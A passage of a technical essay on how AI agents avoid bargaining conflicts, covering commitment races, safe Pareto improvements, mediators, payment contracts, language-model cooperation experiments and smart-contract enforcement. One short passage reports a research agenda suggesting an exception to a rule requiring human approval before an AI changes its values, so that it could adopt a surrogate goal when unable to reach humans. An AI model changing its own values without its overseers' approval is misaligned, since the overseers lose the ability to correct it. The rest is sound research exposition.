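This is the usual version of chicken. If B commits with probability $b$, A expects a payoff of $2 - b$ from offering the procedure and $3(1-b)$ from committing. These are equal at $b = 1/2$, where each agent expects 1.5. Without the procedure, each agent would insist with probability 2/3 and expect 1. The procedure raises the agents' expected payoffs and lowers the probability of a clash from 4/9 to 1/4, but it doesn't end the race to commit.

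Agent A could try to deter B from refusing the procedure by committing to insist if B refuses. If B knows this before it decides, it gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it accepts. But if B commits to refusing before it finds out, the deterrent fails and both agents get 0. The agents are therefore still in a commitment race.

The incentive to commit depends on how many agents yield to a committed opponent. Suppose a fraction $y$ yield and the rest insist. Committing is then worth $3y$ on average. An agent whose only alternative is to yield, for a payoff of 1, gains by committing if $y$ is above 1/3. If it could instead agree on a procedure worth 2, it gains by committing only if $y$ is above 2/3. Agents therefore have less reason to race to commit when most of their opponents insist and a fair procedure is available.

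A defender of deference has replied that contracts describe coordination that agents have already established, and that a contract that is itself an agent can also help maintain it. On this view, a theory of coordination still has to explain how agents should reach such contracts. That is a reasonable limit on what deference is supposed to achieve, but the defender thereby concedes the critics' point that the quality of a procedure doesn't explain why agents would stop racing to commit for long enough to adopt it.

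### Whether updatelessness solves the problem

Some decision theorists think that sufficiently rational agents wouldn't race, because they wouldn't give in to a commitment just for being made first. Suppose two agents can divide \$10. One demands \$6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. The other considers \$5 fair, so it accepts the demand with probability slightly below 5/6. The demanding agent then expects slightly less than $\tfrac{5}{6} \cdot 6 = 5$ dollars, so it would have done better to ask for \$5, however early it committed.

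This policy discourages greedy demands from agents that anticipate it. But an agent may already have committed to demanding \$6 because it expected others to give in, in which case both agents get nothing at least one time in six.

Honest disagreements about fairness also cause losses. In the door example, suppose B considers half the day fair for A, but A demands two thirds. B accepts with a probability slightly below 3/4, so that A's expected share is slightly below $\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the day. If A sincerely believes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair and has bound itself to it, negotiations break down at least a quarter of the time, which is much better than certain breakdown but still a considerable loss.

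An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its initial beliefs. If it starts out confident that most opponents will give in, the best policy may be to insist on its preferred outcome no matter what it later learns. Two such agents will clash. An agent can avoid this by letting its action depend on what it learns about its opponent, but the opponent can then exploit that dependence. The agent therefore has to decide in advance how much to let what it learns influence it, and no answer is right for every set of initial beliefs.

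It isn't clear that greater intelligence would help. As a Go program improves, it becomes more likely to beat a person, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a larger share.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, proposed that an AI could resist influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the narrower claim that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal might still keep the overlap from leading to disaster.

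### Revising a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may not have thought of every possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* is a proposal for handling this. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it considers what prior probability it should have assigned to it. It then follows the policy that would have been best under this revised prior.

In one version of chicken, B moves first and can perfectly predict A's policy. A gets 0 if B swerves and A goes straight, −1 if B goes straight and A swerves, and −10 if they crash.

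1. A assumes that B will respond sensibly to what it predicts. A therefore commits to going straight whatever B does, expecting B to swerve.
2. B goes straight. Only now does it occur to A that some drivers go straight regardless of what they predict.
3. Let $c$ be the probability that A should have given to meeting such a driver. Always going straight would then have had an expected payoff of $-10c$. Swerving whenever B goes straight would have had a payoff of −1, because a sensible B would predict this and go straight too.
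4. If $c$ is above 1/10, an open-minded A swerves. A closed-minded A keeps its original commitment and crashes.

But a sensible B can exploit A's open-mindedness. If B predicts that A will reconsider, B can go straight just to make A think of reckless drivers. A then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded A would have got 0.

Supporters accept this drawback because A would have chosen to swerve in this situation if it had been aware of reckless drivers from the start. Critics reply that agents could now race to do surprising things in order to change what others take into account. Open-mindedness makes a hasty commitment less dangerous, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make one.

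### Commitments that come back

A protocol called Boomerang instead gives agents time to undo commitments that clash. Its name refers to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, only for it to come back in time to be caught. Agents publish their commitments on a shared infrastructure, such as a public ledger or an international body, which records the time of each. There are three basic rules:

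- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
- During the delay, the agent decides whether to keep or revoke its commitment. It submits the decision in scrambled form and reveals it after the delay. Anyone who learns the decision early can revoke the commitment.
- An agent's decision can depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding earlier.

The secrecy prevents a new race. Without it, agents would compete to show that they weren't going to revoke.

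Suppose the winner of a game of chicken gets 10, a driver who swerves gets −20, and both get −100 if they crash. The delay is one minute, and the drivers would collide in three minutes.

1. One second after the start, A publishes a commitment to go straight. B hasn't seen it yet and publishes the same commitment a second later. In an ordinary game, they would crash.
2. At 53 seconds, B submits a scrambled decision to revoke its commitment unless A revokes. Two seconds later, A submits a decision to keep its own.
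3. Once both delays are over, they reveal their decisions. A's commitment becomes binding and B's lapses, so B swerves.

B has a good reason to make its decision conditional. If A keeps its commitment, B gets −20 instead of −100, and if A revokes, B loses nothing. If A thinks B will go straight regardless with probability $r$, A expects $10 - 110r$ from keeping its commitment and −20 from revoking it and swerving. A therefore keeps its commitment if $r$ is below 3/11, or about 27%.

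A fourth rule leaves room for bargaining. The later agent can offer to let the earlier one make its decision depend on the later agent's, and the earlier agent can reject the offer. At 37 seconds, for example, B realizes that both could stop. It commits to stop, publicly declare A the braver driver and pay A 1 if A revokes its commitment. A agrees to revoke only if B keeps this promise. A then gets 11 and B gets −1. Without the fourth rule, B could break the promise after A had revoked. Even with the rule, A could keep rejecting offers until time runs out, hoping for a better one.

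The protocol confines the race to the opening seconds. In the example without bargaining, A gains 30 points by publishing one second before B, because the payoffs would be reversed if B had published first. But two nearly simultaneous commitments no longer have to end in a crash.

This works only if the agents treat the shared record as decisive. An agent that can bind itself in another way, such as by rewriting its own code or staking its reputation, can still present the others with a finished commitment. It could also tell everyone its decision and have a trusted intermediary submit it, which would make the commitment credible before the delay ended. The infrastructure therefore has to be easier to use or more credible than the alternatives, which may be possible only if almost everyone already uses it.

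An agent that expects to win the race also gives up an advantage by making its commitment revocable. The protocol's supporters therefore recommend that agents adopt it before they know which of them would benefit from ruthless commitments. This timing relies on the same kind of ignorance that makes agents willing to defer.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can also reduce the harm from a clash without stopping the commitment race. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) for players who have representatives act for them.

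*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both sides would then avoid the fighting without lowering their chances. They would have to agree on the odds, but not on who deserves the territory.

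In an April 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. An obvious remedy is for each AI to demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each might expect the other to exploit this condition by demanding more, and so keep its unconditional demand.

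A safe Pareto improvement can leave both demands at 60% and change only what happens when they clash. The AIs might simulate a war and honor the result instead of fighting a real one. An agent can also give its successor a *surrogate goal*, which is something new to care about, so that others can threaten that instead of what the agent originally cared about. The successor gives in as often as before, but a threat does less harm if someone carries it out.

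### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how to build safe Pareto improvements in program games. A *renegotiation program* consists of a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with Pareto improvements on them. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
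3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

In the slot game, suppose both defaults are to insist, which would give each company 0. If both programs replace a clash with "both take later slots", each company gets 1 instead.

A has little reason not to add renegotiation to its program. Doing so changes how A's program behaves only if B's program renegotiates to the same outcome, and then neither agent is worse off. This assumes that B doesn't punish A for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if the agents are certain there will be no such punishment, each always does at least as well, by its own estimate, with some renegotiation program as without one.

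But the players may want different improvements. A might want to replace a clash with "A gets the slot", while B might want to replace it with "B gets the slot". This repeats the original dispute and is known as the *selection problem*.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable improvements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a selection function that the players adopted beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap. This function is a small arbitration procedure, and the players have to use the same one. They have no reason to disagree about which one to use, because each can get the same results under a different function by changing the sets it announces.

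Suitable sets guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no further Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes this as the player's least preferred trade. In the slot game, this minimum is the payoff of 1 that a company gets when it yields.

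A more generous fallback would encourage aggressive bargaining. If A offered to settle every clash with a fair coin flip, worth 2 to each company, B would never yield, because by insisting it would get 3 if A yielded and expect 2 if A insisted. With a fallback of 1, a clash gets B no more than yielding would.

The guarantee can be weak for one of the players. In the door example, A gets at least 1/2 in every efficient outcome, but B can get as little as 0. The guaranteed fallback therefore gives A half the day and B nothing, even though the door is free for the other half. The players may agree on something better, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their assumptions about the players' beliefs don't guarantee this.

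### Keeping demands the same

When a clash costs less, agents may demand more. In the mixed equilibrium of the slot game, each agent insists with probability 2/3. If they go on doing so but renegotiate every clash to a payoff of 1 each, each agent expects

$$\tfrac{4}{9}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{9}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{3}{9}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{13}{9} \approx 1.44$$

instead of 1. But insisting now gets an agent either 1 or 3, while yielding always gets it 1, so neither agent has any reason to yield. If both always insist, they clash every time and each gets 1. They are then no better off than they were without renegotiation.

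The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart wouldn't take part. For example, suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone, but only because it expects most counterparts to take part, and would have demanded 50% if it had known that its counterpart wouldn't take part. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

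Agents that always insist in the slot game because clashes now do little harm are in the same position. They treat every counterpart alike, but they would be less aggressive without the prospect of renegotiation. The Center considers it an open question whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The slot game suggests that without it, agents can lose much of the benefit and will clash more often with anyone who doesn't renegotiate.

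The proofs also rely on the idealized assumptions that the players submit their programs simultaneously and that each program can verify how the other would have responded to different programs. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but it hasn't yet checked this carefully. It also wants to revise the program that announces sets of improvements, because the current version offers its fallback even to opponents that bargain more aggressively against it.

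### Keeping the option open

The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty decisions could rule them out. For example, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal when a conflict left it unable to reach any humans. The Center suggests an exception for that case.

The agenda includes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, researching when agents would want such improvements, and preparing to hand some of that research to AI. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's informal impression was that models mostly reasoned poorly about the subject. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants at a February workshop stressed the need to clarify the concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad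 behavior.

Timing also matters for these improvements, because a surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later deflect threats, has little reason to keep those demands modest.

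## Mediators and payment contracts

An arbitration procedure can prescribe cooperation to two agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but each still gains 1 by disobeying. They can remove this incentive by letting a third party act for them, or by agreeing on payments that make defection unprofitable.

### Letting a mediator act

A *mediator* acts for the players who delegate to it. It can't force anyone to delegate. In a *mediated game*, each player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ and a value $d_i$, which is 1 if the player delegates and 0 if it doesn't. The mediator is a function $M$ that turns these choices into the actions that count:

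$$a' = M(a, d), \quad \text{with } a'_i = a_i \text{ whenever } d_i = 0.$$

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition. In an earlier version by Monderer and Tennenholtz, the mediator sees only messages from the players who delegate. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), a mediator that accepts only one message, "act for me", can support any equilibrium that a richer set of messages could.

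Suppose the two delivery companies can each delegate their decision to a mediator. The mediator cooperates on behalf of both if both delegate, but defects on a company's behalf if only that company delegates.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds for B, so both delegating is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if B defects, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

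Without a fee, delegating never earns A less than defecting. If delegating costs $c$, and B delegates with probability $q$ and otherwise defects, A expects $1 + q - c$ from delegating and 1 from defecting, so it should delegate if $q$ is greater than $c$. With a fee of 0.1, A only needs to think B is more than 10% likely to delegate. A has to trust the mediator, but it doesn't have to read B's code or predict B's reasoning.

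The slot game is harder. If both agents delegate, the mediator can flip a coin to decide who insists, which gives each an expected payoff of 2. If only one delegates, the mediator has to insist for that agent, since otherwise the other could get 3 by staying out and insisting. But if the other agent insists too, the one that delegated gets 0. If B delegates with probability $f$ and otherwise insists, A expects $2f$ from delegating and 1 from yielding, so delegating is at least as good for A as yielding only if $f$ is at least 1/2.

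A mediator that can only recommend actions is weaker, because it can support only a correlated equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. It can still be useful in large groups. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) shows that when no player has much effect on any other, a mediator can guide the players to an approximate equilibrium without knowing their preferences in advance. The mediator asks the players for their preferences and limits how much any one answer can change its advice to the others.

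### Deviations by groups

Several agents might gain by leaving a Nash equilibrium together. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group can change its strategies in a way that benefits all its members. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because both agents would gain if they switched from mutual defection to cooperation.

With the mediator, it is a strong equilibrium for both agents to delegate, since no outcome gives both of them more than 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz call a strong equilibrium of a mediated game a *strong mediated equilibrium*.

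In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz gives a condition under which mediators can achieve this in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position. If $k!$ divides the number of players, there is a plan that produces the highest possible total payoff and withstands deviations by groups of up to $k$. With six players, this covers groups of up to three, because $3! = 6$. With seven players, the theorem doesn't guarantee such a plan even for pairs, though one may exist. Finding these plans is difficult, since 20 players can form more than a million groups. Ivanov and colleagues, who trained mediators by reinforcement learning, considered only deviations by single players.

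### Commitments without a shared mediator

Each player can instead have its own representative, as long as the representatives can recognize one another. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of a divorce with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer has the same effect as delegating in the table above.

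Each lawyer responds to the type of lawyer on the other side, not to that lawyer's final action. This avoids the contradictions that can arise when each side's action depends on the other's. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by \$50, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

Kalai and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such commitment devices. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single set of devices can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, provided each player gets at least its minimax payoff. The devices are voluntary, meaning that a player can still take any action without committing, and the other player's device can't detect which action it will be.

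In the proof, a device consists of a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. In the slot game, the devices could work as follows:

1. Both agents choose the plan "A insists if the draw is below 1/2, and otherwise B insists".
2. Each agent picks its number at random. Suppose A picks 0.62 and B picks 0.71. The devices add the numbers and drop the whole part of the sum, which leaves a draw of 0.33. A insists and B yields.
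3. If the agents choose different plans, each takes its fallback action. Both choose "insist" as their fallback, so an agent that departs from the plan gets at most 1.

Neither agent can rig the draw alone, just as when players in a program game combine random strings. Each therefore has an expected payoff of 2, compared with at most 4/3 under Tennenholtz's theorem for program games. With more than two players, the same technique works if the others can coordinate to punish a player who departs from the plan.

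The agents still have to choose the same plan. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The agents will probably choose the same plan if they can talk beforehand, even if nothing they say is binding. It is hard to imagine them doing so without communication.

Commitments can also convey private information. In another of their examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place, player 2 lives at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They can't talk, and without commitments they can find the treasure at most two thirds of the time. With commitments, each player chooses between two devices. The stubborn device commits the player to staying at home.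 The flexible device commits the player to going to the other player's home if the other's device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other's device is also flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet in the right place.

Later work extends these results to games with private information in general. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) characterizes the payoffs that players can reach if they commit after learning their own information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal a player's information only in certain cases, and gives conditions under which agents can cooperate fully without a mediator.

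### A mediator that doesn't punish

The mediators described so far make their clients punish anyone who doesn't delegate. This doesn't hurt the clients in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can in other games. McAleer and colleagues imagine a restaurant booking platform that punishes one person for booking independently by sending everyone else to the same restaurant. Agents that are still learning will rarely all delegate at once, so they will spend most of their time punishing each other.

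Their alternative, the *Pareto mediator*, works in three steps:

1. Each player submits an action and indicates whether it wants to delegate.
2. The mediator works out what payoffs the submitted actions would produce.
3. It considers all the ways to change its clients' actions that leave no client worse off than that, and picks the one with the highest total payoff for the clients.

In the warning game, both agents submit "defect" and delegate. Mutual defection would give each of them 1, so the mediator cooperates for both and each gets 2. If only one agent delegates, the mediator changes nothing. If both delegate but A submits "cooperate" and B submits "defect", A still gets 0 and B still gets 3, because any change would hurt B. Like a renegotiation program, the mediator replaces a bad outcome with a Pareto improvement.

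In two-player games, an agent never does worse by delegating an action than by taking it directly. But in larger games, it may do better by acting directly. Suppose three players can each keep 1 or put it into a pot, which grows by a factor of 1.8 before they share it equally. If all three delegate the action "keep", the mediator makes them all contribute, and each gets 1.8. If one player keeps its 1 without delegating, the mediator still makes the other two contribute, because this raises their payoffs from 1 to 1.2. The player who didn't delegate then gets 2.2. A punishing mediator would prevent this by making the other two keep their 1 as well.

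McAleer and colleagues tested both designs on simulated learning agents. In random games with two players and two actions, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator, but it fell behind as they added players or actions. In a game where two agents collect apples and have to clean a river to keep the apples growing, the agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, because when one agent tried it, the other usually hadn't, and both lost reward.

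The Pareto mediator needs information about how much its clients value each outcome. In a simulation with 300 restaurants, the mediator estimated diners' preferences from Yelp reviews. When these estimates were correct, the result was almost as good as if a central planner had assigned every table. When the diners' hidden tastes mattered more than the estimates, the result was still better than with no mediator, and much better than with the planner, because diners could refuse to delegate.

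Ivanov and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a mediator to maximize total payoff. Agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's aims conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit the agents that did delegate. Ivanov and colleagues solved this by adding constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent.

### Payment contracts

A trusted outsider can also influence agents by promising them money, and sometimes this costs the outsider nothing. Tennenholtz gives an example with two computer users and two servers that also works for the slot game. If the outsider promises to pay A 10 if both agents insist, and B 10 if both yield, then A does best by insisting and B by yielding, whatever the other does. A therefore takes the nine o'clock slot, B takes a later one, and the outsider pays nothing.

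The sponsor can do this for free only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't one, so the sponsor would have to pay each agent at least 1.

The agents can avoid the need for a sponsor by paying each other. A *payment contract* transfers payoff between the players depending on what they do. If $t_i(a)$ is the amount that player $i$ receives when the players take actions $a$, the new payoff is

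$$v_i(a) = u_i(a) + t_i(a), \quad \text{with } \sum_i t_i(a) = 0.$$

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now strictly dominates defection, as it would with any payment above 1, so both agents cooperate and neither has to pay. Each gets 2 instead of 1, so both have reason to sign. But if B is going to refuse, A's signature has no effect, so both agents refusing and defecting is still an equilibrium.

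Contracts can reach outcomes that mediators can't. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, one player can either earn 1 for itself or earn nothing and help the other player earn 10. No mediator can make helping worthwhile, because the helper's payoff would be 0. Under a contract, the other player can pay the helper 5, which leaves both with 5. However, the players need something to transfer that both value. An heirloom, for example, may be worth far less to the recipient than to the giver.

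Mediators can also use payments. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a mediator announces a joint strategy and a payment for each player. Each player's expected payoff after the payment must be at least its minimax payoff. In the slot game, A could always get the nine o'clock slot and pay B 1, leaving each with 2.

### Why both agents have to sign

According to Tewolde and colleagues, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that one-sided promises to pay don't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. So without a joint contract, it wouldn't be enough for each agent to bind itself separately to pay 2 if it defects.

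The reason is easier to see if defection is a little more tempting. Suppose an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3.5 instead of 3. If both promise to pay the other 2 for defecting against a cooperator, both will cooperate and get 2. But A can do better by making a different promise:

1. A drops its promise and instead offers B 1.1 for cooperating when A defects.
2. If A defects, B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If A cooperates, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, because B's own promise still binds it. B therefore cooperates either way.
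3. A defects and gets $3.5 - 1.1 = 2.4$, which is more than 2.

B can do the same, so the original pair of promises isn't stable. With the payoff of 3 used elsewhere, A would end up with slightly less than 2, so this game is a borderline case in which A doesn't gain by switching.

If both agents have to sign, A can't replace its part of the agreement and still benefit from B's, because B can refuse the new terms and then neither is bound. Later researchers therefore studied contracts that all players must accept, and payments that the players promise in small steps. Contracts can still be unequal. If A also had to pay B 0.9 under every outcome, A would get 1.1 from mutual cooperation, which is better than 1.

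### Known plans and unknown outputs

Agents that use a public mediator can read its full plan before they delegate, so they know what it will do in every case, or the odds if the plan includes a coin flip. A payment contract likewise lists every payment. Agents that defer to an arbitration procedure, by contrast, accept it before they know which actions it will prescribe.

A known plan is enough for agents to cooperate in a simple prisoner's dilemma. But someone has to specify an action or a payment for every case, and each agent can see which plans favor it, as with the two rules for sharing the loading door.

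The agents can combine the two approaches. The companies that agreed to warn each other about road closures need a way to commit to following their adviser's rulings. They could sign a contract under which either company pays the other whenever it departs from a ruling. They would know the penalty when they signed, but not how the adviser would rule on rumors or brief closures.

### Tests with language models

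Tewolde and colleagues tested whether such arrangements help language models cooperate. They used the six models that mostly defected without them, and again told each one to maximize its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, there were three other games:

- **Public goods:** Three players each keep 1 or put it into a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
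- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

For mediation and contracts, each model first proposed a design. The players then voted for every proposal they approved of, and a random draw settled ties. A mediator's plan listed one action for each possible number of clients. A contract listed a payment for each action and took effect only if everyone signed.

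The researchers compared these with two arrangements based on past behavior. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's history. One version of reputation also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved toward others.

The researchers proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation as an equilibrium. The proof for repeated games assumes that further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. In practice, the results varied widely. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The final column shows the average after simulated selection among the models.

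| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
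| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were almost level with mediation. In the trust game, repetition did best.

Selection raised the average to almost 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts, because models that used these arrangements well outcompeted those that didn't. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models, so it couldn't produce a new model that had learned to exploit a badly designed mediator or contract.

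### Why reputation did poorly

Reputation's low scores are discouraging because it matters most for agents that rarely meet the same partner twice. The models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. If the partner had defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations, far more often than under the other arrangements.

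The models cooperated less when they had a longer history of play, although it can in theory help an agent tell a free-rider from a player that defected to punish one. The models may have had trouble interpreting the nested records. Cooperation under reputation also tended to fall when further rounds became more likely, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable.

The researchers let each model judge its partner's behavior by its own standards. They didn't test an explicit shared rule for what counts as good behavior, which might have worked better.

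### What the models proposed

Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Of the proposed contracts, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma ensured that no player could do better than cooperate, whatever the others did. In the trust game, most models achieved this only 50% to 67% of the time.

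Some designs in the study's sample prompts would have failed badly. One is a mediator that cooperates for its clients whether one player delegates or both do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose opponent uses this mediator gets 3 by defecting instead of delegating. Another is a contract that charges players 6 for one action and pays them 11 for the other. If the first action is cooperation, as in the study's description of the prisoner's dilemma, the contract rewards defection.

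Voting usually kept bad proposals from doing harm. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players signed the winning contract even more often. A group therefore needed only one member that could design a good arrangement, as long as the others could recognize it.

The weaker models had more trouble using mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best action, then randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o's average score was 0.24 under mediation and 0.45 under contracts. Contracts can also confuse weaker models. In a separate test of the stag hunt, every arrangement except contracts got GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to hunt the stag reliably.

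Even a capable model could do poorly under a contract. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The researchers say Claude is sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. These differences arise when players choose different actions, because the payments cancel out when everyone chooses the same one.

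### What three repetitions can support

The researchers ran each combination of arrangement, game and models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. They acknowledge that three runs may be too few to draw conclusions about individual combinations. For example, Claude's average payoff under contracts in the public goods game was 0.85 with an uncertainty of 0.62, and full cooperation in that game yields only 1.5.

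The overall averages are more reliable. Mediation and contracts both did much better than no arrangement in all four games. But the evidence doesn't establish that contracts are better than mediation in general. Contracts were ahead by about 0.40 in the public goods game, but by no more than 0.04 in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma, and they were slightly behind in the trust game. Repeating the same four games more times wouldn't show whether the lead extends to other games.

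The designs were also too simple for a dispute like the slot game. The mediators had to take the same action for all their clients, so they couldn't make one company insist and the other yield. The contracts specified the same payments for everyone. If a contract made the company that insisted pay 1 to the one that yielded, each would get 2 whichever took the slot, but they would still have to work out which should insist.

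Finally, the software that ran the experiment carried out every plan and every payment automatically, so the models faced no risk that the mediator would depart from its plan or that the other players would fail to pay.

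## Smart contracts and automated arbitration

Outside an experiment, agents need a way to enforce their agreements. People can go to court, but *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an AI agent, and that an agent loses little by breaking a contract. A court might hold the agent's owner responsible, but few companies would sue over one loading slot.

A *smart contract* is a program that runs automatically on a shared ledger and can hold and release assets. The ledger is usually a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain so that none can change it alone. Two agents can use a smart contract as a commitment device by each placing a deposit in it, which an agent loses if it disobeys an agreed arbiter.

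### The slot dispute, step by step

Suppose A and B agree that an arbiter will decide who gets the nine o'clock slot whenever both want it. The contract could work like this:

1. The agents write down which disputes the agreement covers, who the arbiter is, what evidence counts and which rulings are possible (here, "A" or "B"). Both sign, and the contract stores a *hash* of the text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a standard for agent payments, every later message has to refer to this code.
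2. Each agent deposits 3. If only one deposit arrives by the deadline, the contract returns it and neither agent is bound.
3. One morning, both want the slot. A raises a dispute, and each agent pays the arbiter's fee in advance. If one doesn't pay, the other wins by default. The winner gets its fee back.
4. Until seven o'clock, both can submit evidence, such as the warehouse log and temperature readings from the trucks.
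5. The arbiter rules for B.
6. At nine, the gate system reports which trucks claimed the slot. If A yielded, both deposits stay in place for the next dispute. If A insisted, the contract pays A's deposit to B.

The contract can't stop A's truck. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) notes that automatic enforcement works only for assets the contract can technically control. If the warehouse issued its slots as tokens on the ledger, the contract could transfer the token directly to B, and nobody would have to check what A did.

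*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a version for hired agents that needs an arbiter less often. The hired agent deposits a bond before it starts, and under the contract, its work counts as acceptable unless the client challenges it within a fixed period and posts a matching bond. If an algorithm can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it.

### How large the deposit has to be

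In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected penalty for disobeying an instruction to cooperate has to be more than 1. If the arbiter detects a breach with probability $p$, an agent with a deposit of $D$ expects to lose $pD$, so deterrence requires

$$pD > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad D > \frac{1}{p}.$$

The deposit has to be above 1 if the arbiter detects every breach, and above 10 if it detects one in ten. Road-closure warnings may be closer to the second case, because B may never find out that A knew about a closure.

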